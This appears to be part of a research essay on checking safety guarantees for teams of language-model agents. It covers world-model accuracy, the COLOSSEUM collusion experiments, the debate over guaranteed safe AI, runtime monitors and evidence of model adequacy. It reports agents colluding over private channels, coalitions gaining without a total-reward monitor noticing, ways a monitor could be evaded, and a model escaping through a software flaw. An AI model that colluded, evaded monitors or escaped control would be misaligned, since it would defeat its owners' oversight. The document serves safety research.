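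The problem remains when an AI system writes the model. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed automatic checks, such as whether probabilities add up to one, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model over the first three moves. On average, the best language model reproduced 56% of the reference structure and the worst 31%. Some differences may be harmless, such as splitting one state into two, and the language models ran with reasoning turned off. But a verifier could not tell from the automatic checks whether one of these formal models was missing an action.

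### Coalitions nobody listed

If a guarantee holds whatever outsiders do, they cannot break it by colluding. But a coalition that the model does not list can invalidate a guarantee based on equilibrium. It can also prevent a group from reaching a shared goal, because that depends on every member following the plan.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a study first released in February 2026, looked for collusion in teams of language-model agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings, or managed patients and supplies in hospitals. They discussed the task and then acted. The researchers knew the formula for the team's reward, *F*, so they could calculate what other choices would have earned. They call a coalition Δ-collusive if

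*F*(normal outcome) − *F*(outcome with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ.

This measures the team's loss regardless of intent, so two agents that are bad at the task could also meet the definition. A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who benefits. It is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, where regret counts only what an agent could have gained by changing its own choice. A language model also read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

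In the main experiment, 19 models each ran with ten random seeds under three conditions. In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel but received no new instructions. In the third, the two agents had the private channel and instructions to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
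|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. The evidence for this is weak, because about half the models would show a rise in coalition advantage by chance. Across all 19 models, the private channel alone raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. The channel therefore reliably affected what the agents said, but not what they did. A longer test of GPT-4.1 mini found a significant gain in advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

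In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions of agents to benefit themselves while keeping the team's total reward unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, and the team's normalised regret stayed at its usual level of 0.04 to 0.09. When the researchers told coalitions to damage the team even if doing so harmed the coalition too, regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. An owner who monitored only the team's total reward would notice this damage but could miss coalitions benefiting themselves.

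The auditor also has to know which agents are in the coalition. Ten agents can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more, and an auditor who tested them all would find some with a positive advantage by chance.

### Agents that change

Retraining B can break a guarantee that relies on B's preferences, but not one that holds whatever B does. Retraining A can break either kind, because a proof about A's network applies only to the weights it was proved for.

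An auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests how a change of model could go unnoticed. Three agents submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which no bidder can gain by misstating its value. The winning agent valued the item at 90. When the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout, it bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. When they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

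The right agent won every auction, so an owner who checked only the results would have seen no difference. But if another bidder had valued the item at 80 and bid truthfully, a bid of 75 would have lost. A guarantee that relies on B's preferences should therefore specify which version of B the verifier tested, and should lapse when B's company changes B.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can validate a model well enough to justify strong guarantees about AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for trying. Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

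They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

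Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the model to predict everything. Where people are too complicated to predict, it can allow a whole set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks them all. The verifier can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

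(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1% and the agents run for 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%, so guarantees for long-running agents need extremely accurate models. ε also has to be estimated from evidence about the real system, because it can't be derived from the proof.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that this evidence can narrow the gap between model and reality but can never certify that the gap is closed in an open and changing world. A proof covers everything the model allows but cannot show that the model includes everything that matters. Adding detail only produces a larger model with the same problem. They make an exception for bounded systems, such as a circuit whose only requirement is to add two 8-bit numbers correctly. A model of this circuit can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, though a requirement about timing or temperature would bring the problem back.

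Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software but had no proof that it would land safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone who uses a world model still has to show that it matches reality, and would rather examine the possible threats directly.

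Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this criticism and reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is an advantage only if someone then checks the assumptions. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works.

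Part of the dispute is about how much the proponents promise. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson demands simulations of entire human bodies, even though the proposals included narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A proponent who also replied to the essay accepted most of its specific points but argued that stronger adversaries and AI that is better at mathematics would change what is needed and what is possible.

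The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known programme based on these ideas. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, explains why it changed course. In 2024, the programme planned to demonstrate guarantees for frontier AI in safety-critical uses and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement looked less likely, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of widely used software and hardware.

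Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still need to audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic about automating the modelling, and proposes agents that learn a formally analysable model with a measurable error and correct deviations as they work. But Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

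Whether the model matches a group of agents probably depends on how many ways the agents can affect each other. If agent B can affect agent A only through a short list of messages, a verifier can include the whole list in the model. But if B can write anything to A, and A can respond by browsing the web and running code, nobody can list everything that might happen.

### Checking while the agents run

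When a verifier cannot prove in advance that agents will follow the rules, software can check each message or action as it happens. The checking program in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* sits between the agents and returns any message that breaks a rule, for example by skipping a turn, moving the deadline, offering more than there is to share or revealing a sealed bid early. It lets suspicious but legal messages through with a warning.

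The August 2026 experiments tested the program on pairs of agents dividing two goods they valued differently. An even split would give them 75% of the highest possible combined value. Each row below covers 30 negotiations, and the last two columns include only those that ended in a deal.

| Model | Type of negotiation | Deals reached | Average share of the highest value | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
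|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed message format | 100% | 76% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format with checks | 100% | 78% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed message format | 100% | 84% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format with checks | 100% | 83% | 5.8 |

With the fixed format alone, every negotiation ended in a deal. Two of the three apparent failures in Llama 3.1 8B's free conversations were also deals, which the scoring software had missed. The checks made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was small and could have been due to chance.

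The program cannot detect manipulation that breaks no rule, such as a misleading argument for a bad offer. It also failed to make Llama 3.1 8B bid truthfully in the auctions, because no rule compared a bid with the bidder's private value. The experiments did not test two different models negotiating with each other, as agents from different companies often would.

Runtime checks are better suited to "always" goals than to "eventually" goals. A monitor could protect A's owner by blocking any message that contains the password unless it is going to the intermediary, but it could not make the exchange happen. It could miss a password that A had split between two messages, and it would not check the shared notes.

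A monitor with access to a private channel can reduce collusion. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with agents instructed to collude. When a language model read the private messages and reported collusion on the public channel, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In another test, some agents spread a false claim about when a colleague was available. Showing everyone the colleague's true availability cut the number of agents that believed the claim from 8 of 40 to none.

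Checks can also cover the model's assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring each important assumption that software can observe, and deciding in advance how to respond if it fails. In the password exchange, the intermediary could cancel the deposits if C changed a password before their release. Such monitoring can act before harm occurs, but only for assumptions someone has thought of.

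### What would show that a model is adequate

A model can be adequate for one guarantee but not another. A model used to verify A's own protection can leave out B's preferences, but it must include every way B could get the data.

| Guarantee | What the model must get right | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A's data are safe whatever B does | every route to the password or the data | a full list of accounts and connections, a network that blocks everything else, and a failed search by expert attackers |
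| the exchange succeeds if A and B follow the plan | whether each step works and who else can interfere | repeated trials in the live system, with agents such as C running |
| a fine keeps B honest | B's preferences and B's alternatives to honesty | new measurements of the fine at which the current version of B starts to cheat |

Records of normal operation are not enough, because they may not include the conditions that break the guarantee. A 2026 article from the University of York makes this point about autonomous vehicles. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know what happens when visibility or the sensors get worse. The owners of A and B could restart the intermediary during an exchange, have C change the password, or install a new version of B, and then compare the results with the model's predictions.

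Krentsel and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence for each safety claim, the assumptions behind it and the events that would invalidate it. For the password exchange, those events would include a new account with access to the data, a new connection between the agents and an update to A.

The owners could also measure how well their experts find missing routes. An independent team would hide one unlisted route in each of 20 copies of the system. If the experts found all 20, the owners could be 95% confident that they would find at least 86% of similar routes. Real missing routes may be harder to find than planted ones, so the team should base some of the planted routes on past incidents, such as the software flaw that let the OpenAI model escape in July 2026.
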